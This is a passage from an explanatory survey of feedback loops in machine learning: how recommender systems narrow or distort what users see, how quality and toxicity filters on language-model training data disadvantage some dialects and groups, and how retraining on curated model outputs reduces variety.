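The blind spot was much larger with real film ratings from MovieLens, a research website that recommends films. For one user who had rated more than 2,000 films, it covered 75% of the liked films in the test set. The classifier used only each film's genres, which are a crude guide to one person's taste, so it would probably have missed many of these films whichever method picked its examples. Comparing the methods gives better evidence of the filter's effect. The filter enlarged the blind spot for all eight heavy users, while active learning shrank it for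 seven.

When the simulated user rated every item instead of half of them, the classifier moved closer to the truth under active learning and random selection, but further from it under the filter. A developer who responds to a recommender's poor performance by asking users for more ratings of what it recommends could therefore make the recommender worse.

### Why users start to look alike

A system with many users also uses one person's clicks to choose items for others. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user consumed one item, chosen partly for its appeal and partly for its position in the recommended list. An item in tenth place got about 16% of the weight it would have had in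 first place.

The study tested four common kinds of recommender. One ranked items by overall popularity, one matched items' attributes to users, and one relied on what a user's social contacts had consumed. The fourth used matrix factorisation, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from everyone's choices. For comparison, the study included a recommender that ordered items at random and an "ideal" one that used each user's true preferences.

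To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender. They then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. If one person watched films A, B and C and the other watched B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so they subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender.

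When the systems trained only once, after 50 rounds, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained in every round from the tenth on, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap above the ideal level. The overlap then kept rising without a matching gain in what users got from the items. The users who got the least from the items tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

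However, the retrained systems also made recommendations for 90 rounds instead of 50, started with less data, and could recommend items that had arrived since the first training. The experiment shows that frequently retrained recommenders can make users too similar, but not how much of the effect comes from learning from their own recommendations.

Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing recommenders on logged data favours systems similar to the one that collected the logs, because users could choose only from what that system had shown them. MovieLens uses collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked, so other collaborative filters are likely to score well on its data.

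### When exposure changes what people want

In both of these simulations, the users' tastes stay fixed and the system's picture of them goes wrong. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if seeing an item changes how much a user wants it. In their simplest model, each showing changes the user's interest μ in an item according to

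μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b,

where k sets how strongly current interest feeds into future interest and b is a constant push. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the system shows the item. If k is positive, interest moves away from that level exponentially. With b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, for example, 50 showings raise interest to about 117 if k is 0.1 but reduce it to about 0.005 if k is −0.1. A person who becomes more absorbed with each video on a topic has a positive k, and one who gets tired of a song has a negative k.

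They also proved results for a version with random changes. They call a user's interest *weakly degenerate* if it is certain to eventually move further than any given distance from its starting point, even if it sometimes comes back. This happens if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. Interest is *strongly degenerate* if it moves away and never returns. This is guaranteed if individual changes are limited in size and the average push away from the middle doesn't fade as interest becomes extreme.

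The condition for weak degeneracy is so easy to meet that interest moving up or down at random by equal amounts satisfies it, even without reinforcement. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people fear from recommenders, but it depends on how users respond to repeated exposure. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that no one can observe a user's interest directly, so a study of real users would need a good proxy for it.

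They then simulated a system that showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Every recommender except a random one quickly narrowed both its selections and the user's strongest interests to five items. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly made those interests drift faster than did two standard algorithms that had to learn them by trying items out. Better information about users would solve the problem in the two-item example, but here it speeds up the drift.

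Exploration didn't always slow the drift. Adding a little randomness to the recommender with perfect information sped it up, because the recommender came across items whose appeal grew faster. Adding more randomness slowed the drift. The best remedy found was to combine continual exploration with a steady supply of new items, so the system didn't have to keep showing the same ones.

### Which part of the system each loop changes

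A recommender can thus affect the data, the users or both. Pagan and colleagues link each of their five types of feedback loop to a kind of bias. *Representation bias* means the data contain too few of some people or cases. *Measurement bias* means a recorded feature or outcome is a poor proxy for what it should measure. *Historical bias* means the data describe people accurately, but earlier unfair treatment has shaped what they are like.

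| Loop | What the recommendation changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the platform | People who find nothing they like leave | Representation |
| Individual | Users' actual interests | People grow fonder of what they often see | Historical |
| Feature | Users' recorded profiles | A viewing history fills with whatever the system showed | Measurement |
| Outcome | The response itself | A prominent position prompts a click | Measurement |
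| ML model | Which responses enter the training data | An item that the system never shows leaves no record | Representation |

The drift in interests that Jiang and colleagues studied is an individual loop, and the personalisation filter creates an ML model loop. Pagan and colleagues classify the 100-user simulation as a feature loop because its recommendations changed what users consumed but not what they liked.

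A loop can also reduce bias. In the feature-loop run described earlier, accurate new measurements removed an initial underestimate of one group's interest. The outcome loop instead created bias in a predictor that started with none. In that run, average interest in an item, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The system recommended the item to anyone whose predicted interest was above 0.5. A recommendation raised the user's chance of clicking by 20 percentage points, and the lack of one lowered it by the same amount.

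After about 10,000 time steps of retraining, the predictions settled roughly 0.2 above the first group's true interest and 0.2 below the second's, so an average interest of 0.7 looked like 0.9 and one of 0.3 looked like 0.1. Because the model had stabilized, testing it on new clicks would not reveal any error. A user may keep getting recommendations for something they don't care about because its prominence led them to click on it before.

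### Do real feeds narrow?

Whether recommendations narrow what people consume depends on whether you look at each user or at all users together. In a simulation of online retail, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that when users followed recommendations more often, each user's purchases became more varied, but the purchases of all users together became less varied. For example, if a crime reader and a history reader both buy the same bestselling cookbook, each has bought a wider range of books, but their purchases overlap more. Lee and Hosanagar found the same pattern in controlled experiments on a real retail platform, according to the paper.

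*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) instead tracked users over time in a model based on retail and music-streaming data, keeping the rate at which they followed recommendations fixed. With every recommender tested, each user's consumption became less varied as the loop continued. These findings are compatible, because people who follow recommendations may buy a wider range of things than people who don't, but a narrower range than they themselves bought at first.

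A large field experiment shows how much a recommender can fail to learn about its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran for about a week in 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and stopped once one had appeared in the user's feed. The boost so changed at most one video per person, in feeds that typically contain about 400 a day. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

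The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use rose by 2.18% and stayed about 1% higher for six weeks. The mix of recommended videos also changed for at least eight weeks. The share of gaming videos rose by 3.9%, from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%, while the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%.

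Luo and colleagues argue that the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them such videos, so it got too little feedback to correct the mistake, much as with item B. The boost produced the missing feedback, and the system then changed what it recommended. In support of this, they found that the categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched. They also found that users played a larger share of the videos they were shown in almost every category.

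The experiment provides strong evidence that a brief change in exposure can have lasting effects, but weaker evidence for this explanation. Gaming videos gained far more than celebrity entertainment, whose share rose by only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign. The system also uses the time of day, so people who had started staying up later might have got a different mix of videos even if the system had learned nothing new about their tastes.

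The experiment also doesn't show whether retraining narrows feeds. Games gained and books lost, but that change in the mix could make a feed more or less varied. The platform's system also kept learning from both groups' behaviour throughout. A direct test would randomly assign some users to a recommender that retrains on its own logs and others to one that learns from randomly chosen items, and compare the variety in their feeds over several months.

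## What happens to a language model when a classifier chooses its training text?

Language model developers discard text on purpose, whereas lenders and recommenders lose records as a side effect of their decisions. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of boilerplate, stray code, pornography and hate speech. They run automatic filters over it and may keep only a few per cent. The best-documented cases involve web pages rather than interactions, but developers can run the same filters on chat logs, and pass rates work the same way there.

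### How resemblance comes to mean quality

The simplest filter is a block list, which removes any page containing a banned word. Most newer filters use a classifier that scores each page, and they differ mainly in the classifier's training data.

For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI used a reference corpus, a collection of text that the developer assumes to be good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. They trained a logistic regression to tell 240 million words of books, Wikipedia and popular web pages from 240 million words of random Common Crawl text. If w is the share of reference documents among the training examples, an ideal classifier of this kind gives a page x the score

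score(x) = w · p(x | reference) / (w · p(x | reference) + (1 − w) · p(x | web)).

The score depends only on how much more typical the page is of the reference corpus than of the web. "Quality" here therefore means resemblance to the reference corpus, not accuracy or usefulness.

The reference corpus had itself been filtered. Its popular web pages came from links in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29, so a mostly young and male group helped define quality for the rest of the web.

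Some newer filters replace the reference corpus with a language model's ratings. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its developers had the model Llama 3 70B rate pages for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier to predict the ratings. The classifier behind another dataset, DCLM, learned to recognise text that resembles instructions. Toxicity filters usually learn from human labels. Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, learned from online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic.

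The developer then chooses a cutoff, which can matter as much as the classifier. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied Perspective API to C4, the web collection described earlier. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the collection, a cutoff of 0.1 left 57%, and a cutoff of 0.05 left 22%. The strictest filter discarded many documents that the classifier had rated very unlikely to be toxic.

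### Whose writing the early filters removed

Gururangan and colleagues used a GPT-3-style filter to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers to see whose writing it lets through. They compared the average scores of 968 schools with census and school data. Larger schools scored higher, as did schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

Each difference was small, but together they add up. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, as did a 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with degrees. By the study's coefficients, a school of 2,000 students in a fully urban county, where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees, would score about 14 points higher than a school of 250 in a fully rural county, where homes cost $100,000 and 15% have degrees.

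Together, these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and an article's subject could matter more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than ones about food. The data also describe places rather than individual writers. The researchers did not train a language model on the articles that passed.

The filter's scores had little relation to other standards of good writing. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' marks was only 0.12, and which question an essay answered predicted the filter's score far better than its mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. A strict cutoff would remove the prizewinning work before the fan fiction, although a filter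 meant to remove junk doesn't need to rank prizewinners.

The measured gaps between dialects are larger for block lists. The list used for C4 came from a project to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with and without the list. The list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. Deas and colleagues later used the same rough classifier, so these rates are as uncertain as theirs.

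Dodge and colleagues also grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups covered subjects such as medicine, science and law. Among pages that mentioned an identity, those mentioning a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read samples of these pages and found that most were the kind the list was meant to remove, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

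### What the filtered models did worse

Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on each of its three filtered versions. With the strictest cutoff, the chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts fell from 16% to 4% without a prompt, and from 87% to 41% after a toxic prompt. Perspective API, the classifier used for filtering, also scored these outputs, but human raters found less toxicity too.

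The researchers measured how much filtering raised the model's loss on different kinds of text. The strictest filter raised it by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. On tweets, loss rose more for African-American English than for White-aligned English, although the unfiltered model was already worse at African-American English. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about the women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Every version trained for the same number of steps and none showed signs of overfitting, so the changed mix of text probably mattered more than the reduced amount.

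Human raters found the model's replies less toxic after filtering. The average toxicity score fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for prompts in White-aligned English. The samples were small, but they suggest that filtering made the model safer for speakers of African-American English, although it also made the model worse at predicting their language.

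A small difference in loss also does not show that a model treats a topic fairly. Welbl and colleagues proved a limit for filters that block a model's finished outputs. If such a filter lets through at least a share ε of every kind of document, the loss on a document of n tokens rises by at most ln(1/ε)/n per token. A filter that blocked 99% of what a model wrote about women could therefore raise the loss on a 100-token passage about women by no more than 0.046, from a starting value of about 3.4. The researchers warned that filters on training data raise similar concerns.

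Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with four ways of detoxifying GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. One method, which steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. Another method, whose strength could be varied, raised that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting.

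Only one of the four methods, further training on non-toxic comments, resembles filtering a corpus. Human judges rated the other three as less fluent than the original model, but not this one, so the most extreme figures are a poor guide to what corpus filters do. Xu and colleagues' explanation does apply to corpus filters, however. Annotators who don't know a dialect often mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often names the minority it targets. A classifier trained on the resulting labels learns to treat both the dialect and the names of minorities as signs of toxicity.

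### What current filters keep

Newer filters still leave African American Language underrepresented. Deas and colleagues' dialect classifier labelled 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web collection, as African American Language, compared with about 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb's educational subset. The educational filter therefore passed these documents at roughly a thirtieth of the average rate. An educational filter should remove some of them, such as the lists of search terms that the dialect classifier mislabelled.

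The dialect text that survives filtering can also be a poor sample of the dialect. In the filtered version of C4, annotators thought 51% of the texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person, and others were posts by companies imitating the dialect. The block list also changed which grammatical features were most common. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but far less prominent afterwards.

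A filter's training data do not reliably predict which dialect it will favour. Two of the three filters that did not score African American Language lower were trained on Wikipedia, which Gururangan and colleagues criticised for its narrow range of authors.

Developers have also started to apply English definitions of quality to other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated a sample of web pages in 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original pages, and kept the top 10% of pages in each language. For one-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, average benchmark accuracy rose from 38.5% without this filter to 41.4% with the FineWeb-Edu version.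 For an eight-billion-parameter model that used the filtered text only in the last stage of training, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 53.2%.

The larger model scored 61.6% on a test of cultural knowledge, about the same as a model whose filter had learned from multilingual examples of good text. A model whose filter had learned only from English pages scored 59.3%. This suggests that translating an English definition of quality did no extra harm to cultural knowledge. But none of these models finished training on unfiltered text, so the test can't show whether quality filtering itself did any harm.

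The filter also gave lower scores to pages in languages missing from its own training data, even when the pages were well written. Choosing the top 10% within each language, instead of using a single cutoff for all languages, prevents those languages from losing a larger share of their text than others.

The best definition of quality depends on the language and the test. *SmolLM2* compared models trained on equal amounts of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on academic questions, while the DCLM model did better on two tests of common sense. For German, *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that a filter based on DCLM's examples improved results, while one based on FineWeb-Edu's did no better than unfiltered text.

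The language model's ratings are also hard for a classifier to reproduce. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that an Arabic version of the educational classifier scored 0.48 and the English original scored 0.50, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the language model's ratings. The ratings themselves can also be wrong. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), GPT-4o mini sometimes labelled "shut up" as toxic.

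### One tool for labelling, filtering and grading

A biased filter is easier to correct if someone checks the trained model independently of the filter. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on toxicity often lacked such a check. It reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, which Jigsaw is closing at the end of 2026. Researchers had used the API to filter training data in 29 of the papers and to evaluate language models in 61. The API had also supplied the labels for influential datasets, which other researchers then used to train and test new classifiers.

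Using the same classifier to filter training data and to measure toxicity can hide the classifier's errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 passages, of which 20 are abusive and another 30 are harmless but written in a dialect that the classifier mistakes for abuse. The classifier reports a toxicity rate of 5%. After a developer filters the training data with it, the retrained model stops writing in the dialect but still writes 20 abusive passages per 1,000. The reported rate falls to 2%, so the model appears much safer even though it is as abusive as before.

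Welbl and colleagues wrote that they filtered training text with Perspective API because it best matched their automatic evaluation, which used the same tool. They also showed how to detect the resulting errors. After strong detoxification, Perspective API still scored some outputs as very likely toxic, but human raters judged most of these harmless. In the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". The researchers filtered finished outputs with a separate classifier so that the same tool would not both filter and grade them.

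Results from a shared tool also depend on its version. RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test for language models, consists of 100,000 sentence openings, or prompts, with toxicity scores from Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored the same prompts after Jigsaw had updated the tool without a public version history. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net reduction of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. A developer who compared a new model with an old published score could therefore mistake a change in the tool for an improvement in safety.

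Hartmann and colleagues call the result amplification but acknowledge that this part of their argument rests on qualitative evidence. They document most clearly that errors persist because the test contains the same errors as the filter. They did not measure whether the errors grow from one generation of models to the next. Changing tools may not solve the problem, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released.

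Quality filters could create a similar feedback loop, since developers often choose between them by benchmark scores. Deas and colleagues point out that these benchmarks come from sources such as academic exams and are unlikely to contain African American Language. A filter that removes the dialect would therefore not score any lower for doing so.

### Whether large models need the filter

People usually defend quality filtering on the grounds that it produces better models for the same amount of computing. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether this remains true when computing is plentiful. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest, which required a page to contain at least two common English words such as "the", kept 50.4% of the text. The strictest, DCLM's full procedure, kept 2.1%.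 They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the data as often as was useful, and compared the lowest loss achieved with each version.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, however long the training lasted. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on unfiltered text than on the output of any of the five filters, and this happened sooner for larger models.

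The researchers also tested artificial junk, adding documents made of random letters and real web pages with their words shuffled. Both hurt small models, but the harm faded as models grew. With enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them, even when there was several times more shuffled text than ordinary text. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a large model can learn something from it.

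Mohri and colleagues distinguish this kind of junk from text that gives wrong answers. Random strings change p(x), the mix of inputs, while many copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would change p(y | x), what follows a given input. They expect large models to tolerate the random strings but to learn the falsehood from the repeated sentence.

They also worked out when a filter helps, using a simple model in which similar training examples vote on the answer. Let P be the share of the votes that are correct, and let r be the filter's pass rate for wrong examples divided by its pass rate for correct ones. Filtering then improves the log-probability of the correct answer by

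−log(P + (1 − P) · r).

A filter that passes correct examples twice as often as wrong ones (r = 0.5) gains only 0.025 if 95% of the votes are already correct, but 0.29 if half are. If the filter removes nearly all the correct examples that resemble the question, r can rise above 1, which makes the prediction worse.

The researchers estimated how much of Common Crawl is wrong by having a language model check pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one. They chose subjects with distinctive vocabulary, such as world religions and medical genetics, so the result may not hold for topics that attract more misinformation.

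Developers are still far from the scale at which filtering would stop helping. For a model with one billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text filtered with a standard filter called RefinedWeb after about one pass through a collection of 670 million tokens, but it took about ten passes with a collection of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection and estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The estimate is uncertain because the full collection is 24,000 times larger than the biggest one they tested.

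The result weakens one argument for filtering out some groups' text. With plentiful computing power, keeping that text would not make a model worse at the mainstream writing that filters favour. But the study did not test whether keeping the text would make a model serve those groups better. It measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts. C4 had already been filtered with the block list, and FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of African American Language of any collection that Deas and colleagues examined. Welbl and colleagues measured increases in loss that suggest dialect speakers would benefit from keeping the text, though they used a model that was small by current standards.

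The study also does little to weaken the case for toxicity filters. A model that predicts abusive text well can also write it, and developers remove or label such text to reduce that risk. For now, a developer with limited computing power who wants high benchmark scores also has good reason to filter for quality.

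## What happens when a model is retrained on the outputs people preferred?

Text and images made by generative models often end up in the training data of later models. In a *self-consuming loop*, a generative model is repeatedly trained on outputs of its earlier versions. Such a loop can lose information even without a filter. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 outputs, and the next version trains on 1,000 outputs. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, and a model that learns only from this sample will never use it again. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process *model collapse*. Rare outputs disappear first, and after many generations the outputs may vary little and barely resemble the original data.

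Researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate continuations, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Performance fell when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when each generation also trained on 10% of it. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so their output was probably less varied than randomly sampled text would have been.

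*Curation* means choosing some of a model's outputs for training because people or a scoring rule prefer them. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four images for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The dataset JourneyDB collects these chosen images. Chatbot developers can use thumbs-up ratings in a similar way. Curation reduces variety through a different mechanism than model collapse, and would do so even with unlimited samples and a model that learned perfectly.

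### How repeated choice changes the mix

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when the same preferences guide every round of retraining. Let pₜ(x) be the share of output x in round t, and let the reward r(x) measure how much people like x. A person sees K outputs and picks one, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(r(x)). If e^r is twice as large for one output as for another, people choose the first twice as often when they see the two together.

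When K is large, the options include about K · pₜ(x) copies of x. The sum of e^r over all the options is about K · E[e^r], where E is the average over the model's current outputs. The chance that the person picks x is the number of copies times e^r(x), divided by that sum. K cancels, and if the next model reproduces the picks exactly, then

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r].

This is the formula for a filter's effect on a dataset, with e^r in place of the pass rate. It applies again in each round, because the curated outputs from one round determine what the next model produces.

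The average of e^r after one round is E[e^2r] / E[e^r], which can be rewritten as

E[e^r] + Var[e^r] / E[e^r].

A variance is never negative, so the average reward cannot fall, and it rises whenever people like some outputs more than others. If the reward has an upper limit, the average must eventually stop rising, which requires the variance to shrink to zero. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the variance does shrink to zero for any K of two or more. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

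The loop therefore aligns the model with people's preferences by removing whatever they like less. This is harmless if people's only preference is against garbled images, because those disappear and the mix of the others stays the same. But if people mildly prefer one good kind of output to another, the loop removes the less preferred kind just as completely.

Suppose 40% of a chatbot's answers are brief and 60% are detailed, and people favour brief answers by 1.5 to 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of a brief answer by 1.5. The table also shows what happens if part of each round's training data has the original mix.

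| Round | Brief answers, curated data only | 10% original mix | 50% original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 57% | 48% |
| 3 | 69% | 64% | 49% |
| 4 | 77% | 69% | 49% |
| 5 | 84% | 74% | 50% |
| Long run | 100% | 84% | 50% |

When a model is retrained only on curated data, detailed answers eventually disappear, even though people would still choose the detailed answer in 40% of direct comparisons. The formula is exact only for an unlimited number of options. With four options, as on Midjourney, brief answers would reach 47% in the first round, and with two they would reach 45%. Fewer options slow the loop, but detailed answers still disappear eventually.

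The result also connects curation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. RLHF maximises a reward fitted to human comparisons, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. Its ideal solution is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β), where p₀ is the starting model. After t rounds of curation, the mix of outputs is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)), which is the RLHF solution with β = 1/t. Repeatedly retraining on users' picks, without building a reward model, is therefore equivalent to RLHF with a penalty that weakens every round.

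Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, nearly all the outputs showed airplanes within ten rounds.

They then used the classifier's confidence as the reward, whichever class it assigned to the image. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so this seemingly neutral measure of quality made the class shares steadily more uneven. When two-thirds of the training data were real photographs, the shares stayed roughly equal. Average confidence still rose before levelling off, so the real data preserved variety without cancelling all the benefit of curation.

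### How much original data is enough?

When a model is retrained without original data, a tiny difference in preferences can decide the final outcome. If brief and detailed answers start out equally common, whichever kind people favour by 1.01 to 1 eventually takes over, though it would need about 460 rounds to reach 99%.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proved that this instability is general and persists when raters' choices vary randomly. It also proved that the instability disappears if enough of the training data comes from a fixed reference source, such as the original data. If people choose among K options and the reference share is above (K − 1)/K (75% for four options), the loop settles on a single mix of outputs, and small changes in preferences can shift that mix only slightly.

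A smaller share may be enough in practice. In the chatbot example, using 10% original data keeps detailed answers at 16%. But original data also preserves the flaws in the original mix. If 5% of the original images were garbled, a developer who takes half of each round's data from that source reintroduces garbled images every round.

### Tests on language models, with users who leave

In the theory, people influence the model only by choosing among its outputs, but they can also stop using it, as in the dialect example, which changes the requests it receives. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, studied this with language models that continued news articles. They first trained a model on real articles from left-leaning and right-leaning US outlets. In each of three further generations, the current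 model continued new article openings, and they trained the next model on those continuations.

To simulate readers leaving because the model served them badly, the researchers cut the share of left-leaning openings from 40% to 22% over the three generations. A separate classifier then labelled the political leaning of the model's continuations of 1,000 test articles, half from each side. In the main experiments, the model wrote only one continuation per opening, so nobody selected preferred outputs. These experiments therefore tested a self-consuming loop with a changing audience but no curation.

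With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the share of right-leaning continuations rose from 56% to 71%. The share reached 60% in a comparison run that had the same change in audience but used real continuations. The model's own text therefore accounted for most of the rise. The effect was smaller when the researchers restarted each generation from the original base model instead of fine-tuning the previous version. The share reached 65%, compared with 61% for real text.

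The departures themselves seem to have mattered less. In a test with an older model, Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58% to 74% when left-leaning openings became rarer, and to 75% when their share stayed at 40% and the model still received fresh openings. A constant audience therefore produced as much bias as a changing one in this test, although Wang and colleagues conclude that a changing audience speeds up the bias.

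Llama 3.1's political leaning shifted by 15 percentage points, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.2% to 56.5%. Its score for the coherence of its text fell more noticeably, from 2.54 to 2.25 out of 3. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained repeatedly on synthetic data based on Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies. Their demographic bias grew before their results on standard language-modelling measures got much worse.

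Wang and colleagues found the opposite result for a different kind of bias in a mathematics experiment. They made hard olympiad problems rarer in training and compared accuracy on those problems with accuracy on easy school problems. The gap between the two narrowed but overall accuracy fell, so someone who monitored only the gap would have mistaken this for an improvement.

The proposed remedy combines selection with reweighting. The model writes at least four continuations of each opening, and a scoring rule picks the best. The score is a fluency rating plus three times a similarity check, which is +1 if the continuation is close enough to the real one and −1 otherwise. The method also generates and keeps more examples for the disadvantaged group.

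In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, this remedy reduced political bias more than four alternatives did: three simpler ways of selecting outputs, and *accumulation*, which keeps all earlier data, including the original real text. On a second task, which measured whether models came to prefer factual over creative writing, accumulation did better and came close to the results with real data. The researchers present the comparison only in graphs. The remedy's similarity check needs a human-written continuation for every opening, which a company with only users' prompts would not have.

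Selection does not always increase bias. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and ranked the answers by coherence alone. With the audience still changing, the right-leaning share fell from 63% to 61% over three generations, while the coherence score rose from 2.28 to 2.50.

Wang and colleagues set the size of each group themselves instead of observing readers leave, because they had no access to preference data from real production systems. Their results therefore show how an assumed change in audience affects a model, but not whether biased text would drive readers away.

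### When curators want different things

The single winner in Ferbach and colleagues' theory depends on everyone having the same preferences. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, considered two groups with different tastes. A fraction q of choices follow the first group's reward r₁, and the rest follow the second group's reward r₂. With many options, the update becomes

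pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · (q · e^r₁(x) / E[e^r₁] + (1 − q) · e^r₂(x) / E[e^r₂]).

Suppose 60% of users favour brief answers by 9 to 1 and the other 40% favour detailed ones equally strongly. If detailed answers fell to 1% of the output, the second group would still pick them about 8% of the time, which would raise their share to more than 3% in the next round of retraining. The mix eventually settles at 62.5% brief answers, close to the first group's share of the choices.

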